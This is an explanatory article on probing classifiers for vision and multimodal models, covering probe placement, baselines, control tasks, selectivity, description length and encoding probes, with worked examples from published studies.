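# Probing vision and multimodal models: what classifiers trained on their internal representations have found

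## What a probe is and which models it is applied to

Vision models use dozens of layers to turn an image into an output such as a class label or a sentence. Each layer computes a new set of vectors from the previous layer's vectors. Training, rather than a human designer, determines what information these vectors contain, and a person who inspects them sees only long lists of numbers.

Probing tests what information a trained model's internal representations contain. A researcher freezes the model's weights, runs many images through it, and saves the vectors it computes at some layer. She then trains a much smaller classifier, called a probe, to predict a chosen property of each image from those vectors alone. The property can be anything a person can label, such as whether the picture contains a pedestrian or how far away a wall is. If the probe predicts the property on new images better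 than a stated baseline, the property is decodable from that layer.

Language and vision researchers began using probes at about the same time. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces their use in language research to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings (vectors that represent single words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the same method for image classifiers. Others have since applied it to multimodal models, which take in both images and text.

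### A formal definition

Belinkov defines probing in terms of two models and two datasets. The original model f maps an input x to an output ŷ, and its developers trained it on a dataset D_O of inputs paired with outputs. At layer l, f computes a representation of the input, f_l(x), which may be one vector or many. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a prediction ẑ of a property z. Researchers train and test g on a probing dataset D_P, which pairs inputs with values of z. In Belinkov's example, f classifies the sentiment of a text, and g predicts the part of speech of its words, which f was not trained to output.

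The probe's score depends on all four pieces, so it is important to distinguish them. A low score may mean that the layer lacks the property, that the probe is too simple to extract it, or that the probing dataset is too small to learn from. Two image models usually differ in their training images as well as their design, so a higher probe score for one doesn't show that its architecture is responsible. The property z must also be chosen before probing, so a probe can only find properties that someone has thought to label.

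### Four kinds of model and where a probe attaches

An image encoder is a network that turns an image into vectors. Most current ones are transformers, which cut the image into small square patches, give each patch a vector, and update all the vectors together in a series of blocks. After any block, a probe can take as input the vector of one patch or the average of the patch vectors. Some encoders also have an extra vector meant to summarize the whole image, which a probe can use instead. Older convolutional networks compute a grid of positions with many channels at each, and probes can use these values in much the same way.

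A dual encoder pairs an image encoder with a text encoder and is trained to give similar vectors to an image and its caption. CLIP is the best-known example. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, list image retrieval and classification without task-specific training among the uses of dual encoders. Probes can be applied to any layer of either encoder, or to the final vectors that the model compares. The encoders interact only in that comparison, so a probe of the image encoder cannot recover anything from the caption.

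In fused image-text transformers, such as UNITER, LXMERT, ViLBERT and VisualBERT, words and image regions attend to one another. *Vision-and-Language Pretraining* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) divides vision-and-language models into single-stream systems, which put words and regions into one sequence, and dual-stream systems, which keep two sequences but, unlike dual encoders, exchange information between them. A probe on a fused model can take as input the vector for a word, a region or the whole image-text pair. Most of these models take the pair's vector from a summary position, but ViLBERT multiplies an image summary by a text summary, element by element, as *Beyond Image-Text Matching* (Beňová, Košecká and colleagues, 2024) describes. The regions come from a separately trained object detector, so a probe that recovers an object's category from a region's vector may only be reading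 information that the detector supplied.

The fourth kind, the generative vision-language model, underlies most current systems that answer questions about pictures. It joins an image encoder to a large language model through a projector, a small module that maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes how the image becomes N image tokens, which the language model processes together with the prompt, and how the vector at the last position of the last layer determines the probability of each possible next word. A probe can be attached at many points in such a model. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, recorded activations at 61 points in a single model: 32 encoder blocks, the projector and 28 language-model layers. Inside the language model, a probe can use the vectors at the image tokens, the words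 of the question or the last position. *Line of Sight* (2025) averages over the image tokens at a chosen layer.

What a probe result shows depends on where in the model the probe is placed. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) places its probe on the averaged output of the projector, which the language model receives before doing any processing. The test paired questions with unrelated images. Across 13 models, the probe identified the category of the attached image 74% to 79% of the time but stayed near chance on the category that the question called for. So the projector had passed on information about the actual image, but a probe at that point could not show whether the language model then used it.

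### One experiment from start to finish

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, studied why small generative models get simple questions about traffic scenes wrong. One property they examined was which of a truck's two blinkers is on. They rendered images in CARLA, a driving simulator, so that two pictures could be identical except for the blinker. They made 500 images with each blinker on at each of several distances between 5 and 50 meters.

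They then ran the images and the question through each frozen model and stored the output of every encoder block, the projector and every language-model layer. Storing these outputs takes disk space but saves time, because training a probe requires many passes over the data. Alain and Bengio, working with a much smaller network, could run about 100 images a second through the model but read stored outputs for 6,000 a second from disk.

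At each layer, the activations form a table with one row per patch or token. A simple classifier takes a single vector as input, and keeping every row for thousands of images, dozens of layers and six models would have required far too much storage. The researchers therefore either averaged all patches into one vector or averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and joined the two results. For the language model, they also included the vector at the last position, from which the model produces its answer.

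The probe was a linear classifier. For each layer and distance, they rescaled every dimension using the mean and spread of the training images, tried a range of learning rates, and kept the one that did best on a validation set. They repeated this ten times. In most of the experiments, the test images came from a simulated town that appeared in neither the training nor the validation set. Zhou similarly tested the probe on new scenes, using photographs edited to show the same worker near an excavator or far from it. Both versions of a scene stayed in the same fold of the data, so the probe was never tested on a scene it had been trained on.

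Theodoridis and colleagues rescale accuracy so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%. On a two-way question, 75% correct becomes 50%. For the blinkers, probes on the plain average scored close to zero throughout the image encoders, while probes on the left and right averages reached about 85% for one model, Ovis2.5, at 5 meters. The encoder and images were the same, but averaging over the whole picture had removed the information about where each patch was. A low score after such averaging is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks a spatial property. The test sets were also small, with 50 images per answer at each distance. On a two-way question, a probe that gets 90 of 100 images right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 83% to 94%, so small differences between neighboring layers may be due to chance.

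### Alain and Bengio's thermometers

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They let no training signal flow from the probes back into the model, so that measuring the model would not change it. Each probe was a linear classifier trained to predict, from one layer's features, the same classes that the network had learned to predict.

Their main experiment used ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of validation images, barely better than guessing. The error fell at almost every successive block, reaching 31% at the last.

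Some of that fall might come from the probes' inputs growing. To keep the probes manageable, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the image into a single number, so deeper layers with more channels gave their probes more numbers. The final layer gave its probe 2,048 numbers, while the input would give only three if they pooled the raw colors the same way. Their results can be used to check this explanation, because the number of channels stays fixed within each of the network's four stages.

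| Stage of ResNet-50 | Channels | Probe error, first block | Probe error, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Depth explains most of the fall in error. The error falls within every stage, where the width of the probe's input stays the same and so cannot explain the change. At the first two borders between stages, the number of channels doubles but the error hardly changes, and at one of them it rises by a point.

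Alain and Bengio attached probes throughout a small, untrained convolutional network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Although the network's weights were random, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% along the network, with the largest improvement at the first nonlinear step. Random layers can make digits easier to classify, so a good probe score does not by itself show that a network has learned anything. The next section covers the random baselines used for this reason.

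They also used probes to find a fault in a 128-layer network they had built, which was too deep to train normally. After they added a connection that skipped the first half, the network learned and its loss looked healthy, but probes showed that the first half still carried no useful signal.

The steady improvement with depth impressed Alain and Bengio most, but it is also the result that generalizes least. They probed for the classes the network had learned to output, and a classifier's last layer is linear, so training pushes the final features toward a form that a linear probe can use. Training does not push features this way for other properties. In the driving study, probes could partly decode a nearby pedestrian's walking direction from the middle layers of some image encoders, but less so from later layers.

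### Information that is present and information that is decodable

The ResNet-50 result is puzzling because all the information in the last block comes from the pixels, yet a probe predicts the class better from the last block than from the pixels themselves.

Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The data processing inequality is I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) for any chain X → Y → Z in which Z depends on X only through Y. If X is the true class, Y the image and Z a layer's activations, then no layer can hold more information about the class than the image did. The layers change the form of the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

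A linear probe can fail on as few as four points. The exclusive-or (XOR) function labels each corner of a square, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), as 1 if exactly one of its coordinates is 1, and as 0 otherwise. A linear probe predicts 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0. To get the two points labelled 1 right, it needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. To get the other two right, it needs b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These results contradict each other, so no linear probe can get all four points right. The best linear probe gets three right, for instance with x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, and so scores 75%. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) gives a proof by contradiction of this kind and credits the original observation to Minsky and Papert.

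*Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) adds a third coordinate, x₃ = x₁x₂. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ then equals the label at each of the four points (0, 1, 1 and 0), so a linear probe scores 100%. Because the first two coordinates determine the third, a layer that computes this product makes the label linearly decodable without adding information about it.

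Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a measure. Choose a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average prediction loss that any member of V can reach on Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y|X) the lowest it can reach when it does see X. The usable information is the difference:

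I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers that output probabilities, it is what a linear probe can get at. In the exclusive-or example, with the four points equally common, the best such classifier on two coordinates gives every point a probability of one half, and the usable information is zero. With the product added it comes as close to one bit as one likes. Mutual information is one bit in both cases. (The example also hides a trap: a probe trained in the usual way settles on one half everywhere, and may never find the line that gets 75%.)

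Xu and colleagues say their measure of usable information violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because a computed feature only makes existing information more usable. They differ only in wording. The inequality holds for mutual information, which assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, but not for usable information, which doesn't assume this.

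### Linear, multilayer and per-patch probes

Linear probes are the most common kind. Their training problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution, and a poor score is unlikely to be due to failed training. Alain and Bengio cited the loss of convexity as a reason to hold off on multilayer probes.

A multilayer probe has at least one nonlinear step between input and answer. It could solve exclusive-or from the two original coordinates by computing the missing feature itself, so its success may reflect the probe's own computation rather than what the layer represents. As Belinkov describes, some researchers prefer simple probes for this reason, while Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 for the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of the information a representation contains. But by the data processing inequality,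 a perfect probe would never do better on any layer than on the pixels, so finding out what a network's layers have accomplished requires a limit on the probe.

The choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe sometimes makes little difference. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), a nonlinear probe on image-encoder features beat the linear one by at most 0.02. But those probes drew on a pool of only 200 images, which gives a more flexible classifier little chance to outperform a linear one.

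A third type of probe predicts a value for every patch. Depth is the typical example. The label is a map of distances, and the probe (usually called a head) produces its own map by applying the same weights at each position. Simple heads use one patch vector at a time. More complex ones combine neighboring patches or several layers, which raises the same concern as multilayer probes. Ordinary linear classifiers can also be used to study location. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), on diagrams, tracks how their accuracy varies across patch positions.

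### Benchmarks that are also called probing

In research on image-text models, "probing" often means scoring a model's outputs on a benchmark, without training a classifier on its activations. SVO-Probes, a dataset from 2021, pairs short captions such as "A girl sitting on grass" with one image that fits and one that differs in the subject, the verb or the object. Winoground tests whether a model can match two captions made of the same words in different order to the right images, and VALSE tests whether it can tell a true caption from a minimally altered false one. A failure on these benchmarks does not show whether the relevant information was missing inside the model or was present but did not affect the output.

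Results of this kind also depend heavily on which output researchers score. Beňová and colleagues ran four fused models on SVO-Probes. Asked to judge whether image and caption matched, the models accepted about 95% of the true pairs but rejected only about 20% of the false ones, which looks like a failure to understand verbs. The researchers then hid the verb in true captions and had the same models fill it in. The right verb was among the top five guesses about 74% of the time. This test is easier, and it does not depend only on vision. With the whole image masked, accuracy fell by only about 13 points, so the models relied heavily on the words of the caption.

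## Baselines and controls: how to read a probe's accuracy

Belinkov gives the example of a probe that predicts a property correctly 87.8% of the time and asks whether that is high or low. Answering requires something to compare it with. Language researchers have developed several comparisons, each of which rules out a different uninteresting explanation for a good score. Most of them also work for images, some with changes.

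### Simple baselines and upper bounds

The simplest comparison is the majority baseline, the score of a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the most common answer. A probe that detects pedestrians with 87.8% accuracy beats this baseline by 37.8 points if half of the test images contain a pedestrian, but by only 2.8 points if 85% contain none. Beating the baseline shows that an imbalanced dataset alone doesn't explain the probe's accuracy, but the model may not have made the property any easier to decode, because a probe trained on the raw input might beat the baseline too.

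One baseline is to probe the same layer of a randomly initialized model, which has the same design but keeps its random starting weights. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports a similar comparison for ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained recurrent network running on ELMo's word vectors.

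The second layer may have learned more about parts of speech than the difference of 0.3 points suggests, because probes can reach the same score using different information. The untrained network preserves the identity of each word, which usually determines its part of speech, while the probe on the trained layer may rely on something else. A random baseline shows how much training raised the score, but not what information the probe used.

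Upper bounds help show how high a probe's accuracy could go. Belinkov lists human performance, the best published result, and a dedicated model trained to predict the property directly from the input. If people agree with the labels only 90% of the time, a probe that scores 87.8% has little room to improve. If a dedicated model reaches 99%, the gap means that either the layer has lost information or the probe can't extract it, but the upper bound doesn't show which.

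### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe has parameters of its own and learns from many labelled examples, so it might memorize the answers instead of finding the property in the representation. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. They gave each distinct word one part-of-speech tag at random, with about the same frequencies as the real tags, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might be a verb in every sentence. To get these tags right, a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag, and it can only guess for words that were not in its training data. They then defined

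selectivity = accuracy on the probing task − accuracy on the control task

Their results for ELMo's first layer show how much the two accuracies can diverge.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags but was much better at memorizing arbitrary ones, so its small lead may come from extra capacity. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular remedy at the time, did not help consistently.

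Selectivity also helps interpret the random baseline. The linear probe's selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. Since the probe on the second layer relied less on word identity, its 96.6% accuracy is better evidence that ELMo learned something than the near-tie in accuracy with the untrained network suggested.

A problem with selectivity is that accuracy on the random tags also depends on the representation. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that the linear probe scored 75.7% on random tags with the untrained network, 71.2% with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. The probe has the same design each time, so the differences must come from the representations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a similar problem with a probe that works by prompting the model. That probe scored 74% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score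 on real ones. This made it appear to be the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes entirely from the probe. Control tasks are still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents them as the way to test whether a high score reflects the probe's own capacity.

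Images have no obvious counterpart to the distinct word. In *Response Wide Shut*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) probed seven image-text models for object categories, counts and positions, using randomly shuffled labels as their control. If every image gets its own random label, even a probe that memorizes the whole training set can only guess on new images. Chance-level test accuracy would then be no evidence about the probe's capacity, though a score above chance would indicate a mistake, such as test images in the training set. To measure memorization, a researcher needs either the accuracy on the training images or one random label for each group of images, such as all pictures of one scene, with the same groups in the training and test sets.

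In the language-model study *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching a given hidden state into a model will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from earlier in the chain of reasoning, so a probe might detect only the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results did better than matching probes trained on the shuffled labels. The same controls would suit probes on image patches, since sky tends to be at the top of a photograph and the main object near the center.

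### Control functions and information gain

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, kept the real labels and degraded the representation instead. A control function c takes the representation R and removes something from it. The information gain is the amount of information about the property T that disappears as a result:

G(T, R, c) = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

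H(T | R) is the uncertainty about T that remains once R is known. In the experiments, R was a word's vector from BERT, a transformer language model, and c replaced it with a vector that is the same in every sentence. The gain measures how much information the context adds about T. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits and the fixed vectors, which came from fastText, left 0.39, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than the fixed vectors in only five of eleven languages. On grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

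So a good score for BERT on parts of speech comes mostly from word identity. The exact size of the gain is less certain. The estimate for Turkish was −0.13 bits, but the true gain can't be negative because c(R) is computed from R. Probes only estimate the remaining uncertainty, and the estimate was evidently less accurate for BERT's vectors than for c(R). Small positive gains may contain errors of the same size.

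*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that control tasks and control functions are equivalent as long as the control is randomized, so the choice is largely practical. For images, control functions are often easier to apply. Averaging all patch vectors, as in the driving study's blinker test, is a control function that removes their positions.

### Description length

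Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who has only the representations.

In the version that is easier to implement, called the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block contains t₁ labels, each of which can take K values, and costs t₁ log₂ K bits. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. The total is

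L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their representations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

In an invented example, 1,000 images each have one of two labels, and sending the labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. At layer A, a probe needs 100 examples before it can give every correct label a probability of 0.9. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each and the remaining 900 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. At layer B, the probe needs 500 examples to do the same, and the total is about 576 bits. Both probes end up with the same accuracy, but the property is much easier to learn from layer A.

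Voita and Titov tested description length on Hewitt and Liang's random tags. On ELMo's word vectors, which don't yet include context, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. The real tags are more regular, and their description length was correctly shorter, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random tags. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but description length never ranked the random tags as more regular. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In one comparison, the trained network scored 97.8% with a description length of 192 kilobits, and the untrained network scored 95.7% with 294 kilobits.

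They also tried a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and got similar results. The two codes may not agree on images, because Blier and Ollivier had earlier found that the variational code compressed MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of small images, much worse than the online code did. The online code is therefore the safer choice for images. With either code, the result still depends on the type of probe and how it is trained.

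### Control datasets

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a model encodes a property only when its training task requires it. They trained sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the model choose an answer. They compared these models with others trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

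Probe accuracy barely changed. For one type of network, probes identified tense with 82.8% accuracy when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it had been trained normally, against a majority baseline of 50%. The words that signal tense differed between the probe's training and test sets, so the probes can't have reached these scores by memorizing them. A high probe score is therefore poor evidence that a model needed the property for its task.

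Much of the information about tense came from word vectors learned in an earlier training task. When the same type of network started from random word vectors, the score fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. Similarly, generative vision-language models usually start from an image encoder already trained for another purpose, so a property that a probe finds in one may not come from its later training on questions and answers at all. Probing the encoder before and after that later training would separate the effects of the two stages. A full control dataset is harder to use because it requires retraining the whole model.

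### The dispute over probe size

Hewitt and Liang favor small probes. If a representation preserves everything in the input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it, so the probe's success shows little about the representation. They also attribute some errors to excess capacity. Their multilayer probe often tagged names ending in -s, such as "Operations" in "Cara Operations Co.", as plural, and their linear probe did so less often. They suspect that the multilayer probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and then combined them itself.

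Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues derive their preference for the strongest probe from an inequality. A probe's expected loss, written H_q(T | R), is never lower than the true remaining uncertainty H(T | R). It follows that

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

and a better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the truth. On this view, there is no difference between learning a task from a representation and finding the information there. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why anyone should penalize memorization, which is part of knowing a language. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorizing. As for the names ending in -s, the multilayer probe was more accurate overall, and they take its mistakes as a reason to use an even better probe.

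They accept that their argument has an awkward consequence. BERT almost certainly gives every sentence a different set of vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of language rather than of BERT. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a property can be extracted, and acknowledge that many who preferred simple probes already had this in mind.

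*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) showed that simplicity alone is also a bad basis for choosing a probe. With the simplest probes, vectors that encode only which word is present beat BERT's vectors at predicting parts of speech, because such probes can use little besides word identity. The paper proposes plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes and keeping those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Complexity can be measured by the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix, or by how well the probe fits shuffled labels in its training data. The paper also criticizes description length, because its value can depend on prior assumptions about which probes are simple. It recommends harder tasks, because the difference between BERT and simpler vectors was far clearer when probes predicted a sentence's whole grammatical structure than when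 they tagged single words.

The two sides measure different things. Research on what a network's layers accomplish needs a limited probe, which supports Hewitt and Liang's position. But one small probe isn't enough. In their experiments, a multilayer probe found the word on which each word grammatically depends 92.3% of the time, against 89.0% for the simpler probe, so some of the information may be nonlinear. Reporting results from both kinds of probe, as Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues did for image-text models, takes little extra work.

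How much memorization matters also depends on the data. Common words recur thousands of times in a text corpus, so memorizing their tags helps on the test set. Individual photographs rarely recur, but rendered datasets reuse the same streets and vehicles, which a large probe could learn to recognize. Testing on an unfamiliar town, as in the driving study, reduces this risk.

### Untrained image networks, patches and pooling

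Baselines with random weights matter at least as much for images as for language. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, and even random filters preserve local structure, which helps explain why Alain and Bengio's untrained network made digits easier to classify. A useful baseline therefore has the same architecture as the trained model, and the probe uses the same layer and pooling for both. Comparing a trained transformer with raw pixels, or with an untrained convolutional network, would mix the effects of training and architecture.

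Patch size and resolution also affect the comparison. An image 224 pixels square yields 49 patches if each is 32 pixels wide, and 256 if each is 14 pixels wide. Each of the larger patches covers about five times as much of the image, which matters when a probe reads a single patch vector. If a probe averages over 256 patches, an object that covers two of them contributes less than 1% of the average directly, although attention may have spread information about it to other patches. Probe accuracy on small objects can therefore differ between two encoders solely because of patch size or resolution.

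Where a probe attaches can matter as much as the choice of encoder. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran linear probes on 15 image encoders and 18 datasets. They always averaged the patch vectors and left out the special summary vector. They probed the steps inside each block as well as its output. Moving the probe from the final output to the best location raised accuracy by up to 10 points.

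This is enough to reverse a ranking. Among encoders with 307 million parameters, DINOv3 averaged 79.8% at the final output and DINOv2 averaged 78.0%. If only DINOv2 were probed at the best location for each dataset, its average would rise to 80.4% and it would appear to be ahead. Doing the same for DINOv3 would raise its average to 81.5%. These higher figures are optimistic, because Odonnat and colleagues picked the locations by test accuracy. The location that was most often best, an activation inside the block, also usually has more dimensions than the block's output, so a linear probe there has more weights. Accuracy alone can't show how much of the gain comes from those extra weights.

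### Baselines with only the text or only the image

When a model takes in both an image and a caption, a probe may find the answer in the caption. If the caption begins "Two dogs", a probe can probably read the number of dogs from a fused model's vector for the picture. Published probing suites have had such problems, including a label leak in VALUE, a suite for fused models. Random baselines and control tasks don't catch this, because the information is in the representation.

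A text-only baseline estimates how much of a probe's accuracy the text alone can explain. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on vectors from a text-only model, or from the original model with the image replaced by a blank one. But a separate text model may be better or worse at language than the model under study, and the original model may respond oddly to a blank image if it wasn't trained on any. An image-only baseline estimates how much the image alone can explain.

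In a hypothetical example, a researcher probes a fused model for whether a scene is indoors or outdoors, using equal numbers of indoor and outdoor images.

| Input (invented figures) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (majority baseline) | 50% |
| Caption only | 80% |
| Image only | 78% |
| Image and caption | 85% |

The probe's 85% accuracy at recognizing scenes is 35 points above the majority baseline, but the caption alone accounts for 30 of those points. The image adds only 5 points to the text-only baseline of 80%. This understates the visual information in the model, since the image alone gives 78%, but most of that information is also in the caption. To isolate the image's contribution, the researcher could pair each caption with one indoor and one outdoor picture. The caption-only score would then fall to 50%, and anything above it would have to come from the image.

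The size of the test set matters too. If the two scores came from separate sets of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of their difference would be about 1.7 points, and a 5-point lead would probably not be due to chance. With sets of 200 pairs, the standard error would be 3.8 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Testing both probes on the same pairs usually gives a more precise comparison.

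Chandhok and colleagues made a similar comparison using written answers rather than probes. On common objects, the generative model LLaVA-1.5 scored 90.2% with the image, while a language model without the image scored 8.7%, close to the 6.6% expected by chance. On dog breeds, the scores were 19.9% and 11.6%. Text alone therefore accounted for more than a third of LLaVA-1.5's lead over chance on breeds, but almost none of it on common objects.

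### Visual properties that stand in for one another

Properties within an image tend to occur together. Boats are usually on water, and distant cars look small. A probe trained to detect boats may detect water instead, and it would still beat a majority baseline and a probe on an untrained network. It could also have high selectivity.

Chandhok and colleagues measured how much the background can help a probe recognize objects in photographs from the COCO dataset. Their probe on the image encoder of LLaVA-NEXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, recognized the main object in 77.5% of the original images. It scored 63.7% when the object was blacked out to a silhouette but the background was left in place, and 47.9% when the same silhouette was on white. The background therefore added about 16 points when the object's details were missing, so part of the probe's accuracy on the original images may come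 from recognizing the surroundings.

The cleanest remedy is to make images that differ only in the property of interest, like the driving study's blinker pairs. When that isn't possible, researchers can use conditional probing, introduced by Hewitt and colleagues in 2021, which gives the probe the suspected substitute as an additional input. If the representation still improves the prediction over the substitute alone, the substitute can't account for the whole score. This method controls only for substitutes the researcher has thought of, so it can miss some of the many others in a photograph.

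### The encoding probe

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, deal with several correlated properties at once by reversing the direction of the probe. Instead of predicting a property from the activations, their encoding probe predicts the activations from a list of known properties. It uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. The measure of error is the unexplained variance,

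UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

where SS_res is the sum of squared prediction errors, SS_tot is the total squared variation of the activations, and R² is the usual share of variance explained. The researchers fit the probe with all the properties, then remove one and fit it again. The increase in UV is what that property contributes beyond the others. If two properties overlap completely, removing either one changes nothing, and only removing both raises the error.

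The encoding probe was tested on speech and text models. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with up to 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with up to 70.3%, but these figures aren't comparable because one task has many more classes than the other. The encoding probe reversed the order, with error rising more when the features for speech sounds were removed than when the speaker's identity was. In a version retrained to identify speakers, the top layers encoded almost nothing except the speaker, even though an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from them.

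Shen and colleagues also separated grammar from vocabulary. For both BERT and the speech models, removing grammatical features from the list raised the error even when word vectors stayed in it, so the word vectors can't account for all of the grammatical information. But a better description of each word might have left less for grammar to explain.

The size of each set of features also affects its measured contribution. When the researchers compressed the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25, the measured contribution of vocabulary fell to about 57% of its original value. At 10 dimensions, it fell to 29%. Comparing the same property across models is therefore safer than ranking different properties within one model. A property with a small measured contribution may still be important to the model, because the model may depend on a direction in which the activations vary little. Testing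 this requires changing the activations, for instance by erasing the property.

To use the method on an image encoder, researchers would need to label each image for many properties. Separating an object's category from its background would require labels for both, and for other properties that might matter, such as color, size, position and distance. The images would also need to include unusual combinations, such as boats on land, because regression can't separate properties that always occur together. Rendered scenes could supply both the labels and the combinations, but results from them might not hold for photographs.

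The researcher would also have to decide what counts as one example. Shen and colleagues used short slices of sound, and the nearest equivalent in an image is a patch. A patch at the edge of an object includes some background, so its labels would need to be proportions rather than categories. Because neighboring patches are very similar, all patches from one image would have to go into either the training data or the test data. For a fused model, the list would also need to include features of the caption, or the researcher could attribute variation to the image when it comes from the words.

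## Objects, attributes and position in image encoders

Early studies probed convolutional image encoders, mostly with artificial pictures in which researchers could vary one property and hold the others fixed. Most encoders now use transformers instead, but these studies still give some of the clearest evidence of how training changes what a probe can decode.

### Color, shape and texture in convolutional networks

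Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 pictures, each of one object with one of ten shapes, ten colors and ten textures. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to recognize one of these properties while the other two varied independently. They then trained linear probes to predict all three properties from the upper layers of these networks and of untrained copies.

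Even in the untrained networks, the probes decoded color, shape and texture above chance. Color was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and shape was easier to decode than texture. Training a network on one property raised the probe's accuracy for that property, unless it was already perfect, and lowered accuracy for the other two, though both stayed above chance. A probe's poor accuracy on a trained network may therefore be due to the training rather than the architecture.

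Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on data in which two properties predicted the label equally well. Color was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture, the same order as before training. In some layers of AlexNet, shape became harder to decode than in the untrained network, although it predicted the label perfectly.

A related experiment without images used an exclusive-or rule, which a linear probe can't decode from the input. The label matched this rule 90% of the time and a simpler, linear rule 80% of the time, yet the trained network relied on the linear one. Linear probes did poorly at decoding the exclusive-or rule from the network, and nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

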